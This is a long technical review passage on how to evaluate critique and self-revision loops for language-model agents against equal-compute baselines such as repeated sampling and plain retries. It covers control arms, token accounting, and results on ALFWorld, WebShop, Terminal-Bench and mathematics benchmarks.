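A weak baseline makes almost any critic look good. In Yang and colleagues' WebShop tests, the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 13.49 and GPT-4o averaged 25.48. Both scores are well below the 45.6 that Yao and colleagues got from a program that buys the first search result, although the two papers used different test requests. An agent that does worse than this program is probably failing at something basic, such as using the right format or completing a purchase. Yang and colleagues' TextCraft results also look odd, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct succeeded only 2% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 10% of the time.

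A critic that gets such an agent to finish its tasks can raise its score by tens of points, but a clearer prompt might do the same. Before adding a critic, developers should count how many attempts end in an invalid action, reach the step limit or give no final answer, and fix what they can in the agent's prompt.

It also helps to repeat the test with a stronger actor. In Park and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, the full system, including its fine-tuning, raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter actor from 25.4% to 78.3%, a gain of 52.9 points. The 14-billion-parameter actor reached 77.2% without the system and gained only 4.9 points with it, while the 32-billion-parameter actor gained 8.1. Testing only the smallest actors would have greatly overestimated the gain for larger ones.

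### A success signal inside the loop

The environment can accidentally reveal to the critic whether the agent succeeded. WebShop, for example, shows the score on the page that follows a purchase. A critic that reads this page before writing advice for the next attempt is using outside feedback that a real shop wouldn't provide. Liu and colleagues showed their judge a neutral message instead of this page.

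ALFWorld reveals success in a different way, by ending an attempt as soon as the agent reaches the goal. The agent never has to decide that it has finished, and a critique can't lead it to undo completed work. This resembles the right-answer check that made self-critique look better than it was in early reasoning experiments. In WebShop and τ-bench, the agent decides when to buy or when to end the conversation, so they are better tests of whether a critic can judge when to stop.

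Park and colleagues' fine-tuning during the test also depends on a success signal. Without a reliable check, a deployed version could learn from its own mistakes as if they were successes.

### Training tasks from the test pool

A critic or actor trained on the test tasks may have memorized their solutions, which is a possible problem with Yang and colleagues' ScienceWorld results.

Park and colleagues scored each task before training on it, then reran earlier tasks as a separate check. Success on those tasks rose from 75.1% to 80.3% on ALFWorld, from 68.0% to 71.3% on BabyAI-Text and from 36.8% to 38.2% on WebShop. Some of the increase may come from general learning, since the system was also improving on new tasks. Whatever the cause, counting the reruns would have raised the reported scores.

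Training and test tasks can be separate but still share much of their content. Zeng and colleagues trained on one set of 100 WebShop requests and tested on another, but both sets used the same 1,000 products. Their results therefore show that the agent can handle new requests in a familiar shop, but not necessarily in a new one. Vasudev and colleagues set a stricter test by using their critic on ALFWorld without training it on any ALFWorld attempts. ALFWorld's "unseen" test set also has room layouts that don't appear in the training tasks.

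### Where a critic can still help

The formula for recoveries and disruptions implies that a critic raises success only if the recovery rate divided by the disruption rate is greater than *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the agent's success rate without a critic. The table shows how this condition applies to some of the stronger general models that researchers have tested without a critic.

| Benchmark | Model | Success without critic | Recovery rate needed, relative to disruption rate |
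|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | More than 4.2 times |
| BabyAI-Text | GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | More than 2.8 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.9% | More than 1.9 times |
| τ²-bench, airline and retail | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | More than 1.9 times |
| TextCraft | GPT-4o | 64.0% | More than 1.8 times |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | More than 0.5 times |

None of these results comes from a late-2026 frontier model with reasoning enabled. Such a model would probably do better on most of these benchmarks, leaving a critic less to fix. The TextCraft figure is especially dated, as are Yang and colleagues' ScienceWorld averages of 46.9 for GPT-4o and 49.2 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A 4-billion-parameter model has since reached 79.1 on ScienceWorld through reinforcement learning without a critic.

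Training has also substantially raised small models' scores on ALFWorld and WebShop. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 66.1% of WebShop tasks. Liu and colleagues raised these figures to 83.8% and 73.6% by having JEV score each action during training, and the finished model needed no judge. Training can therefore achieve about the same ALFWorld result as a critic that raises an untrained model to 78%, without extra calls at run time.

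WebShop appears to leave the most room for improvement, but a critic can't fix every failure. The reward depends partly on product attributes that the agent never sees. Yao and colleagues extracted these attributes from common two-word phrases in product descriptions, so a purchase that looks right can still lose points. Even expert shoppers failed to earn the full reward on 40.4% of requests.

ALFWorld is still useful for testing small actors and for studying mistakes in the order of steps, but its average score is a poor test of critics paired with strong actors. An actor that succeeds on 80.6% of the 134 tasks fails only 26. A critic that corrected a quarter of those failures and caused no new ones would add about five points. For stronger actors, τ²-bench and Terminal-Bench are better choices, as long as the chosen actor still fails often enough. Their tasks are longer, the agent has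 to decide when it has finished, and the critic can check the work against written rules or program output.

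## Designing a comparison that separates revision from extra compute

Adding a critic to an agent changes several things at once. The models generate and read more tokens, and the agent may take more environment steps or make more attempts. The critic may add new information, such as a success signal, expert trajectories or the knowledge of a stronger model. Some methods also train the actor, the critic or both. Any of these changes could explain a score above the single-pass baseline.

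### Counting one case

Critique-Guided Improvement needs 11 generations per step instead of one: five candidate actions, five critiques and one revised action. The ratio of tokens can be quite different. Suppose that the history is 2,000 tokens long, an action takes 50 tokens and a critique takes 150 (invented figures):

| Per step | Single pass | With critiques | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 1 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 | 11 |
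| Tokens written | 50 | 5 × 50 + 5 × 150 + 50 = 1,050 | 21 |
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 5 × 2,000 + 5 × 2,050 + 3,000 = 23,250 | 11.6 |
| Actions sent to the environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A baseline could make 21 independent attempts if matched with the revision method on tokens written, 11 if matched on tokens read, and only one if matched on environment actions. Researchers therefore have to choose which resource to match before comparing the methods.

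### Which costs to count

Mirzaei counts every token the model generates, including critiques, reflections and checks that never appear in the answer. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. It leaves out the tokens the model reads, which account for a larger share of the compute for agents because the model rereads a growing history at every step. If each step adds *d* tokens, an agent that takes *T* steps reads about *d* × *T*² ÷ 2 tokens, unless the software stores and reuses its processing of the earlier text.

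Counting only output tokens usually favours methods with a critic or judge, since these have to reread the work. In Mirzaei's mathematics experiments, a model that picked the best of its own eight answers read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, while repeated sampling with a vote read 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei included input tokens, this judge trailed the vote by 9.1 points instead of 7.7 in one test.

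An agent also pays for its actions, for example when it calls a commercial search engine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, combine both kinds of cost in one sum of money:

total cost = token cost + Σ (calls to tool *i* × price per call of tool *i*)

The token cost is calculated from the provider's separate prices for input, output and reused input. Because prices change, researchers should also publish the raw token counts.

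A budget is only an upper limit, and agents often stop well short of it. Liu and colleagues gave a ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro different limits on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-browsing questions:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches made | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 7.87 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| ReAct | 30 | 13.77 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| ReAct | 100 | 14.24 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
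| ReAct, shown its remaining budget | 10 | 8.48 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

With ten times the limit, the agent made fewer than twice as many searches. Two methods with the same limit of 100 calls can therefore differ greatly in how much compute they use, so a matched comparison needs to measure actual use. In the last row, a short status message after each tool call improved accuracy as much as the higher limit did, so a critique method that also tells the agent how many steps remain has an advantage unrelated to its critiques.

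Iteration counts are even less comparable. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier WebShop comparison between Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search, a method that returns to earlier states and tries several next actions from each. Both nominally had 30 iterations, but the tree search could try up to 30 × 15 × 5 = 2,250 actions, while 30 ordinary attempts of 15 actions each would try at most 450.

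### A control arm for each difference

A *control arm* is a version of the experiment that either removes the critiques but keeps one of the loop's side effects, or removes one component and keeps the rest.

| What the loop adds | Control arm | What the full method's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A longer attempt | A single pass that continues until it has cost as much | The value of a critic over more of the agent's own work |
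| More attempts | Independent attempts with the same selector | The value of revising over starting afresh |
| Another try after a failure | A retry with no critique text | The value of having the text |
| More text in the prompt | A generic critique, or one that describes a different mistake | The value of the critique's content |
| A success signal | A scalar verdict, such as "wrong" | The value of the explanation |
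| A better-informed critic | A critic that sees only what the actor sees | The value of the extra information |
| Extra training | The same fine-tuning without critiques | The value of the critiques apart from the training |

Raising the limit is not enough to make a single pass longer, as the BrowseComp figures show. Each time the agent proposed an answer, Liu and colleagues replied that it still had tool calls left and should explore other sources. They ended the attempt only after the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row.

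Researchers can test a selector by keeping the attempts fixed and changing only how the final one is chosen. Mirzaei had a model choose among eight of its own answers, then took a vote among the same eight. The model and answers were identical, so only the method of choosing could explain a difference.

Zeng and colleagues controlled for the critic's knowledge on the customer-service tasks by giving their expert critic no privileged information. The critic had to judge each step using only the conversation, the company's rules and the tool descriptions, which is all the agent has when it acts.

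The choice of critic used for comparison can change how a result is interpreted. *ToolRM* (2025) describes a critic trained to review function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate tools. Its critiques raised a small model's accuracy by 11.4 points over no critic, but by only 2.0 points over critiques from the same critic model before that training. Without the untrained critic as a control, the training's effect would have appeared nearly six times as large.

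A control that gives the agent only a scalar verdict tests whether it needs an explanation or only needs to know that it failed. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), models attempted planning problems and puzzles, and a reliable checker returned either a bare verdict, the first error or, in two of the three domains, every error. In two domains, more detail lowered performance, and repeating the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer helped about as much as feedback did.

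A mismatched critique must closely resemble the real one. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a *placebo* with the same template, number of rounds, amount of history and number of detected faults as the real feedback. The placebo differs only by randomly reassigning the faults to the inputs, which makes the feedback false. A vague remark such as "check your work" would be a weaker control because it is also shorter and less specific.

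### Retrying without the critique text

Shinn and colleagues included a plain retry arm in their original ALFWorld experiment, but many later comparisons with Reflexion leave it out. Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retry using three models. The agent had up to six attempts at each task, with a full reset after every failure. It either tried again with no record of its failures or first read the notes that Reflexion had written about them. Both arms shared a first attempt, so luck on that attempt couldn't favour either. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts, on 640 small web tasks from MiniWoB and 100 WebShop requests.

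| Benchmark | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Reflexion did better in four cases and worse in two. Only the 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop was clearly larger than chance would explain.

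Even that gain doesn't show whether reflection was the best use of the compute, because the experiment gave both methods the same number of attempts, not the same number of tokens. In that case, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per request and plain retry about 21,700. The extra tokens would have been enough for roughly 18 more plain attempts at each request that retrying left unsolved. Those attempts might not have helped much, since the first five retries had fixed only 11 of 72 failures, but we can't rule that out from this experiment.

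In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks, the result depended on when the researchers stopped counting:

| Attempts allowed | Plain retry | With reflections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 76.1% |

The agent with reflections had solved 12 more tasks than plain retry after three attempts, but only two more after six. By then, 15 tasks had been solved only by the agent with reflections and 13 only by plain retry. On 100 HotPotQA questions with five attempts each, plain retry answered 50 correctly and the agent with reflections answered 49.

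Reflections may help partly by making the agent try different actions. In versions of the experiment that randomly showed or hid the reflections, the ALFWorld agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 37.6% of retries without reflections and 10.9% with them. No exact repeat succeeded. Raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, might provide some of the same variety without extra text.

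A retry arm that mostly repeats itself is too weak a control. In Shinn and colleagues' HotPotQA experiments, plain retries at a temperature of 0.7 solved none of the questions that the agent had first failed, whereas Bai and colleagues' retry arm, which used a different model, solved 14 of 64. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) varied the temperature on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4o-mini, plain retries solved more puzzles at higher temperatures, and at 1.0 they solved every puzzle with half the money available. Researchers should tune the retry arm's temperature on separate tasks before comparing that arm with reflection.

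### Replacing the critique with irrelevant text

Mismatched text is a less common control in agent experiments. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a related test with small tool-using agents, which tended to repeat a call they had just seen fail. When the transcript showed a different call failing instead, the log-probability of the original call fell by 13.7 natural-log units, which removed most of the effect. The presence of the failed call in the context thus made the agent more likely to copy it. A critique that quotes the rejected action could also make the agent more likely to repeat that action.

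İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a fuller set of controls on program repair, which has no multi-step environment. Three very small code models tried to solve problems that they had failed in all eight earlier attempts, which gave 290 combinations of problem and model. Each arm generated four new programs per combination. The number solved depended on what the model saw:

| Text in the prompt | Solved |
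|---|---|
| The problem only | 26 |
| The problem and a failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic remarks | 11 |
| The same, with facts from running the tests | 26 |

The model solved 15 more cases with test facts than with generic remarks in the same layout, so the content of the facts seems to have mattered. But starting afresh worked just as well, so the facts apparently only offset the harm of showing the model its failed program. Comparing the feedback only with generic remarks would have made it look valuable, while comparing it only with fresh attempts would have made its content look irrelevant. The result may not carry over to larger models, and in a small separate sample the model did better with generic remarks than with test facts.

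### Matching the cost step by step

Mirzaei's procedure for reasoning problems can be adapted to agents as follows:

1. Log every token read and written, every tool call and every environment action. Include failed attempts, critiques and the work of any judge.
2. Run a pool of independent single-pass attempts at each task. Mirzaei used 16.
3. For each number of attempts *n*, draw *n* from the pool at random, apply the selector, and record the result and the cost. Repeat this many times (200 in Mirzaei's case) and average. The averages form the repeated-sampling curve.
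4. Read the curve at the critique method's own average cost, interpolating between two values of *n* if necessary.
5. Subtract the curve's result from the critique method's result on each task, then average the differences.
6. *Bootstrap* the average: draw a new set of tasks from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval.
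7. Correct for the number of comparisons. The Holm method multiplies the smallest of *m* p-values by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it.

If *n* attempts cost Cₙ and succeed at rate Sₙ, the interpolated success rate at cost *c* is:

S(c) = Sₙ + (Sₙ₊₁ − Sₙ) × (c − Cₙ) ÷ (Cₙ₊₁ − Cₙ)

One of Mirzaei's tests shows why measured token use matters. Self-Refine made seven model calls per question but generated only 1,784 tokens, while a single sampled answer took 297, so the fair comparison was with six independent answers rather than seven. Interpolating the baseline's accuracy between two measured points slightly favors the critique method, because a straight line between two points on a curve that is levelling off lies below the curve.

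The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Measuring how much the result would change if the same agent ran again requires repeated runs of both methods.

The outcome can also depend on the budget. Potamitis and Arora found in equal-cost tests on HumanEval that simple prompts with retries beat Reflexion within the available budget, but they expect Reflexion to overtake them with a larger one. Researchers can run the critique method with one, two and three rounds, plot its performance against cost, and compare that curve with the one for sampling. They should report the cost of training separately because it is a one-off cost that doesn't fit on either curve.

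### Selectors, resets and stopping

Step 3 needs a selector, and Mirzaei could use a simple vote for mathematics. Action sequences can't be voted on in the same way, because two successful attempts may take the same actions in a different order or reach the goal by different routes. A vote still works if the task ends in a short answer. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a second model pick the most common answer from several search attempts. For other tasks, the selector has to be a test or a judge.

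How the final attempt is selected can matter more than the critiques. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five independent attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task. A single attempt succeeded about 68% of the time on average. With five attempts, the success rate was 72.3% when the model judged its own work and 82.0% (pass@5) when the benchmark's tests picked the winner. Without the tests, the agents achieved less than a third of the possible gain over a single attempt.

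Both arms of the comparison need the same access to outside checks. If a critique method retries until the tests pass, repeated sampling should be able to use the tests too. If the critique method submits an answer without knowing whether it is correct, comparing it with pass@5, which counts a task as solved when any of five attempts is correct, would be unfair to it. Potamitis and Arora acknowledge this limit in their own work, where retries on HotPotQA stop when the answer matches the reference answer, which a user wouldn't have.

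Independent attempts also require resetting the environment or running several copies of it. An agent working in someone's live email account can do neither, so a fair baseline there is a longer single pass, or an agent that samples several candidate actions at each step and chooses one by a vote or a score before acting. In the invented example above, the same number of written tokens would be enough for 21 candidates per step.

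Even with resets, the agent may not face exactly the same task again. In Bai and colleagues' MiniWoB experiment, every attempt used a new instance of the same type of task, so a reflection helped only if its lesson was general. In WebShop, the agent retried the same request, so a note about a particular product could still be useful.

When runs stop at the first success, a method that succeeds early also uses less compute, which complicates the comparison. Researchers should apply the same stopping rule to both arms and average compute over all tasks, solved and unsolved.

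### Reflexion on ALFWorld without a retry arm

Park and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 24.6% of 134 ALFWorld tasks in a single pass, using 55,000 tokens per task. With Reflexion, it solved 40.3% in up to three attempts, using 150,000 tokens. They didn't test three attempts without reflections.

If every task had the same 24.6% chance of success on each independent attempt, three attempts would solve:

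1 − (1 − 0.246)³ = 57.1%

This is the highest possible figure for independent attempts with that average. When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts partly go to easy tasks that would have succeeded anyway and to hard ones that keep failing. All four cases below have a single-pass success rate of about 24.6%:

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved in three attempts |
|---|---|
| 24.6% on every task | 57.1% |
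| 49.2% on half of the tasks, zero on the rest | 43.4% |
| 56% on 44% of the tasks, zero on the rest | 40.3% |
| 100% on 24.6% of the tasks, zero on the rest | 24.6% |

Reflexion's 40.3% lies within this range. The reflections may have raised the result by as much as 15.7 points, made no difference, or lowered it by as much as 16.8 points.

Bai and colleagues' retry arm suggests that the true figure is well below the maximum. Their ALFWorld agent started at 56.7%. If every task had the same chance of success on each attempt, three attempts would have raised this to 91.9%, but the agent reached only 67.2%, achieving about 30% of the possible gain. If the same proportion applied to Park and colleagues' agent, three plain attempts would solve about 34% of the tasks, and the reflections would have added about six points. This is only a rough guess, because the two agents used different models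 and software.

The token counts also leave the question open. If each attempt used 55,000 tokens and the agent stopped at its first success, up to three plain attempts would average 128,000 to 138,000 tokens per task, depending on how difficulty varied. That is slightly less than Reflexion used, but failed attempts tend to be longer, which could make up the difference.

The missing plain-retry arm would take little compute. The agent failed 101 of the 134 tasks on its first attempt, so retrying each of those twice would take at most 202 more attempts and about 11 million tokens.

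## What equal-budget comparisons have found

Researchers first ran equal-budget tests of revision on single answers, such as programs and solutions to mathematics problems, because budgets are easy to measure and answers are easy to check. In these tests, revision usually did no better than independent attempts when the model relied only on its own judgement. The few tests on agents match budgets less exactly, and their results depend heavily on whether the agent gets outside evidence that it has failed.

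### Repairing programs or writing new ones

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared two ways of spending a fixed number of programs. A model can write all of them independently. Or it can write a few, see which of the task's tests they fail, explain each failure and write repairs. Either method succeeds if at least one program passes the tests. With *n* first programs and *r* repairs of each, the total is:

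k = n + n × r

The fair comparison is therefore with the pass@k of independently generated programs. The table compares two ways of using a similar budget with GPT-4 on 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems from interviews and competitions.

| First programs | Repairs of each | Total | Success rate relative to independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 times |
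| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 times |

If independent programs solved 60% of the problems, a ratio of 1.05 would mean that repair solved 63%. Repair did better with ten starting programs than with two, probably because a larger and more varied set is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Extra repairs of the same programs were rarely worth the compute.

GPT-4 gained at most 8% from repair at any setting. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly overall, and only when it wrote many initial programs, but it gained up to 34% on the competition problems. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict where repair would help, because the problems where a model easily repairs its programs are also the ones where a new program is likely to work.

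Repair did better when a stronger model wrote the explanations. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained Code Llama's failures, or GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's, repair beat both self-repair and independent programs at all budgets. These results clearly favor critiques, but the comparison was only with the weaker model working alone. GPT-4 might have done better still by writing the programs itself. In a small further test, replacing GPT-4's own explanations with ones from human programmers raised the share of repairs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6%.

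### Why independent answers make a strong rival

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to five sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with a limit of 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This was enough for a vote among 20 independent answers, ten tries with nine reflections under Reflexion, or three rounds of debate among six copies of the model. Voting scored highest on four of the five sets and matched the other methods on the fifth, HotPotQA. Reflexion did worst of the three.

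The debate results suggest a reason. The first six answers in a debate are independent, so up to that point debate is as accurate as voting. It falls behind voting once the copies are shown one another's answers, and the answers become less varied with each round. A revised answer likewise depends on the draft before it, so it can repeat the draft's mistake.

Voting among independent answers also has a limit. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. A majority vote among five answers is then right 68% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, and adding more answers lowers that further. Voting therefore can't fix errors on questions where the model usually makes the same mistake, which is where a good critique would help most.

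Some early results did favour more elaborate methods. Tree of Thoughts, in which a model evaluates partial solutions and abandons weak ones, beat voting on Game of 24 with GPT-4, though it lost with GPT-3.5. Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget and found that revising answers in sequence sometimes works better than sampling them in parallel.

### Thirty-six comparisons on mathematics

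The 2024 study used 100 questions per set and reported no confidence intervals, so chance could explain many of its smaller differences. In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with confidence intervals and matched the budget to the measured compute of each method. The test used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Seven methods were tested on each of the two smaller models and four on the largest, which gave 36 comparisons across the two question sets.

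No method was significantly better than a vote among independent answers with the same budget, and ten results were significantly worse. All ten came from three methods in which the model inspects its own work. The table shows how many percentage points each scored below the vote. An asterisk marks a significant difference after correction for the number of methods tested in that row.

| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Model picks the best of eight |
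|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

Forced Reflexion, Mirzaei's own variant, always reflects and retries three times. Only two of the ten losses, presumably the two largest, stay significant after correction across all 36 comparisons. The consistent direction is more persuasive than any single entry, but the 18 entries aren't independent findings, because the methods in each row share the same questions and the same vote.

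Self-Refine fell behind voting mostly because voting improved on a single answer and Self-Refine didn't. With the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500, the same as a single answer without critique, though its three rounds of critique used nearly five times as many tokens. With the same number of tokens, voting scored about 2 points higher than one sampled answer on GSM8K and about 5 points higher on MATH-500. Forced Reflexion did slightly worse than the single answer, with two fewer correct answers on GSM8K and five fewer on MATH-500.

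The published version of Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never retried. It still scored 3.9 points above the equal-budget vote on GSM8K, a difference well within chance, because it was in effect answering once, with little compute. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. A different judging prompt might have led to more retries. Studies of agents that decide when to revise should report how often the agents do so, since this can't be inferred from the final score.

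### Judging against counting

When Mirzaei had the model and a vote each choose from the same eight answers, the vote did better in all six settings.

| Model and benchmark | Model's choice | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

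The difference was significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. The gap shrank mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model chose a different answer from the majority on 55 questions, and the 7B model did so on 24. When the 7B model's choice differed from the majority answer and exactly one of them was right, the model's choice was right in a third of cases on MATH-500 and a fifth on GSM8K. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the vote. The counts are too small to predict what a much larger model would do.

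On MATH-500, a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer cut off some long solutions before the final answer. This hurts methods that produce a single answer more than it hurts voting, which can still give a result when a few answers are missing. Mirzaei repeated the analysis for the 7B model on the 109 questions that every method had answered. Self-Refine's loss shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Letting the model pick the best of eight answers went from 2.4 points behind the equal-budget vote to 2.7 points ahead, a significant lead. These 109 questions are probably easier than the rest, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

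The experiment is also limited as evidence about agents because its models are small and nothing in the task responds to a wrong step. In addition, the baseline for revision would be weaker on tasks where voting can't be used to choose among results.

### Five attempts at Terminal-Bench

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues gave agents five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, either independently or in sequence. In the sequential version, a second agent running the same model read each attempt and reported why it failed or succeeded. The next attempt started in a fresh sandbox with that report, so the critique came between attempts, as in Reflexion.

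In one experiment, the agents had no access to the benchmark's tests. The version that made independent attempts submitted the one the model itself judged best, and the sequential version submitted its last attempt.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Five independent attempts | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
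| Five sequential attempts | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 69.3% |

Independent attempts led by 3.0 points on average, or fewer than three tasks. Most of this lead came from GPT-5.4, which did worse with revision than with a single attempt. For the other two models, the lead was 1.7 and 1.1 points. Each figure is an average of two runs, so considerable noise remains. For example, the single-attempt baseline for GPT-5.4 mini was 59.4% here and 56.9% in the companion experiment with tests, even though a single attempt doesn't use the tests.

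That companion experiment let both methods submit any attempt that passed. The sequential agent also learned whether each attempt had passed before it tried again. The average results were:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.6% | not applicable |
| Five independent attempts | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Five sequential attempts | 76.9% | 87.1% |

Revision has a lower reported pass@1 than independent attempts and a higher pass@5, but the two pass@1 figures probably measure different things. Wang and colleagues define pass@1 as the average result over all attempts, and pass@5 as the share of tasks with at least one success in five attempts. By that definition, five independent attempts should have a pass@1 close to the 67.6% of a single attempt. The reported figure is 82.0%, the same as the pass@5 for independent attempts, so it seems to be the score of the attempt that the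 tests selected. If the pass@1 for revision does follow the definition, the average attempt in a revision sequence was about nine points better than an independent one.

On pass@5, which is a like-for-like comparison, revision led by an average of 5.1 points, or between four and five of the 89 tasks. Its leads with the three models were 5.6, 6.2 and 3.5 points. The margin of error depends on how many tasks only one method solved, which the paper doesn't report. For example, if revision solved eight tasks that independent attempts missed, and missed three that they solved, its lead would be 5.6 points with a margin of error of 7.2 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because revision led with all three models, but the models all worked on the same tasks, so their results aren't independent.

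Wang and colleagues matched the number of attempts, not tokens, and the sequential version uses extra tokens to write and read the reports. A second experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that these extra tokens don't explain its lead. Ten independent attempts solved 88.7% of tasks, while five sequential attempts solved 90.4% and ten solved 93.1%. Without tests, independent attempts scored 73.6% and sequential ones 71.6% with ten attempts, both slightly lower than with five.

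The tests in this experiment also determined the final score. A user with a command-line task seldom has such complete tests in advance, and an agent that relies on its own weaker tests may gain less.

### Three research proposals or one reviewed proposal

Answers to open-ended tasks cannot be chosen by vote or checked with a decisive test. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers one such task, in which an agent searches the scientific literature and proposes a hypothesis. Three models then score the proposal from 1 to 10 for qualities such as originality and feasibility, using earlier papers as evidence.

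Mo and colleagues also tested a loop in which the agent sends its draft to a panel of simulated experts for critique. The critique lists weaknesses in the draft's novelty and feasibility, a suggested repair and a next step. The agent can then search again or revise. As a control, the researchers ran the agent three times independently and kept the highest-scoring proposal. The results below cover four models.

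| Method | Model calls | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One run | about 7 | 5.31 |
| Loop with critiques | about 21 | 5.55 |
| Best of three runs | about 21 | 6.10 |

The best of three runs clearly beat the critique loop on three models and tied with it on the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B. That model also gained the most from critiques, scoring 0.61 points higher than in a single run. The two strongest models gained almost nothing.

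The score of 6.10 is an upper bound, because the same critics selected the proposal and gave the final score. Choosing the highest of three noisy scores raises the average even when the proposals are equally good. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of about 0.93 points between runs would produce the whole gain of 0.79.

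Choosing one of the three independent runs at random would bring the expected score back to 5.31, below the loop's score. To match the loop, a selector would need to capture about 31% of the gain from perfect selection. On Terminal-Bench, the models' own choices captured about 30% of the corresponding gain. A selector that good would make the three runs roughly tie with the loop, but the two tasks differ so much that this is only a rough guide.

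### More consistent office work

Critiques may also make an agent more reliable without enabling it to solve more tasks. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied office jobs such as reconciling spreadsheets and drafting reports. For each task, language models first write a list of required tests and quality criteria, try the list on deliberately flawed examples, and fix any faults they find in it. The list then stays unchanged while the agent works. After the agent delivers a result, a critic runs up to three checks, such as recalculating a completion rate from the source rows, and explains what failed. The agent can revise twice.

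The table compares three ordinary attempts with three revised ones, all by an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash. WorkBuddy Bench Office has 50 tasks, and the researchers used 104 from Claw-Eval.

| Benchmark | Method | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy Bench Office | No critiques | 66.7% | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| WorkBuddy Bench Office | With critiques | 70.7% | 84.0% | 56.0% |
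| Claw-Eval | No critiques | 89.7% | 98.1% | 78.4% |
| Claw-Eval | With critiques | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.5% |

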